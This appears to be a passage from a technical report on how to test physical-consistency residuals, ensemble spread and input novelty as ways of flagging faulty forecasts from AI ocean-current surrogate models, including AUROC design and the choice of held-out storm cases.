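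The sea-level offset is easier to detect over a whole region than in a single cell. In one cell, a 10 cm jump in half an hour gives a residual of 6 × 10⁻⁵ m/s, which is hard to distinguish from interpolation error. Over the 800 square kilometres of the Florida region, the same jump amounts to 44,000 cubic metres per second of water with no source, which is more than the tide brings in at its peak.

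The noise test should add errors at the cell centres, where most surrogates predict currents. Noise of 1 cm/s added directly to the faces would give a residual of about 10⁻³ m/s, and interpolating from centres to faces halves this. There is some evidence that residuals reveal such noise. In a test with simulated waves, Gopakumar and colleagues found that the residual map showed noise where the field should have been zero, although the prediction looked accurate.

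With 100 clean cases and 100 faulty ones, the AUROC comes from 10,000 pairs. The developer should compare every faulty case with every clean one, not just its own original, because a forecaster never has a clean copy of the same day. A fault on a calm day therefore has to stand out against the normal residuals of a storm. Repeating the test at half and twice the size of each fault shows how large an error must be for the check to detect it reliably.

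For the smoothed fields, the developer needs a two-sided alarm, which also sounds when a score is unusually low for the reference model.

### Comparing the checks on real forecasts

Developers can test physical checks by adding errors to a finished forecast, but this doesn't test the alternatives, ensemble spread and input novelty. Ensemble spread measures how much several surrogates disagree, and input novelty measures how far the inputs lie from the training data, so editing the forecast changes neither. Comparing all three methods requires forecasts with errors that the surrogates made themselves.

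The test set should contain whole storms left out of training, not just random days, because a day in the middle of a storm resembles the days on either side, which may be in the training data. According to an article by Quesada Webb, researchers have found that AI weather models struggle to predict unprecedented events, so the set should also include conditions beyond the training range. For the coast, the developer could rerun the reference model with winds 50% stronger than any in the training data. At the Florida computing speeds, 20 such runs of 12 days would take about 55 hours on 512 processor cores.

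The developer runs the surrogate on the same cases, marks each forecast as good or bad using a tolerance, and calculates the AUROC of each score. A test with 20 bad forecasts leaves an uncertainty of about 0.05 in the AUROC, as in the airflow study. With 100 bad and 900 good forecasts, the uncertainty falls to about 0.02. These figures assume independent cases, so the number of storms matters more than the number of forecasts.

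The volume residual and the ensemble spread should miss different errors. A misplaced eddy can pass the physical checks, but five surrogates may put it in different places, which would raise the spread. Noise in a single surrogate's currents should raise the residual even when the inputs are ordinary. However, the spread will probably miss the Florida surrogate's error in a storm, as the volume residual does, because the surrogate receives no wind and all five copies would predict an ordinary tide.

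How the developer builds the ensemble also matters. Running one network several times from slightly different starting states takes little compute, but the ensemble's spread could be too small to serve as a warning. Selz and Craig (2024), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that large disturbances grew in AI weather models roughly as they did in a physics-based model, but very small ones grew too slowly. The members of an ensemble that starts from tiny differences could therefore agree too closely. Independently trained surrogates avoid this problem, although they can still share errors from the training data.

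The developer should also calculate the AUROC separately for storms and for ordinary days. If most bad forecasts occur in storms, any score that rises in strong winds will have a high AUROC over the whole year, even if it cannot distinguish a good storm forecast from a bad one. The volume residual is likely to have this problem because its floor rises with the speed of the currents. If the residual and the ensemble spread both have an AUROC close to 0.5 within storms, neither can show which storm forecasts to reject, and it is safer to run the numerical model for every storm outside the training range.
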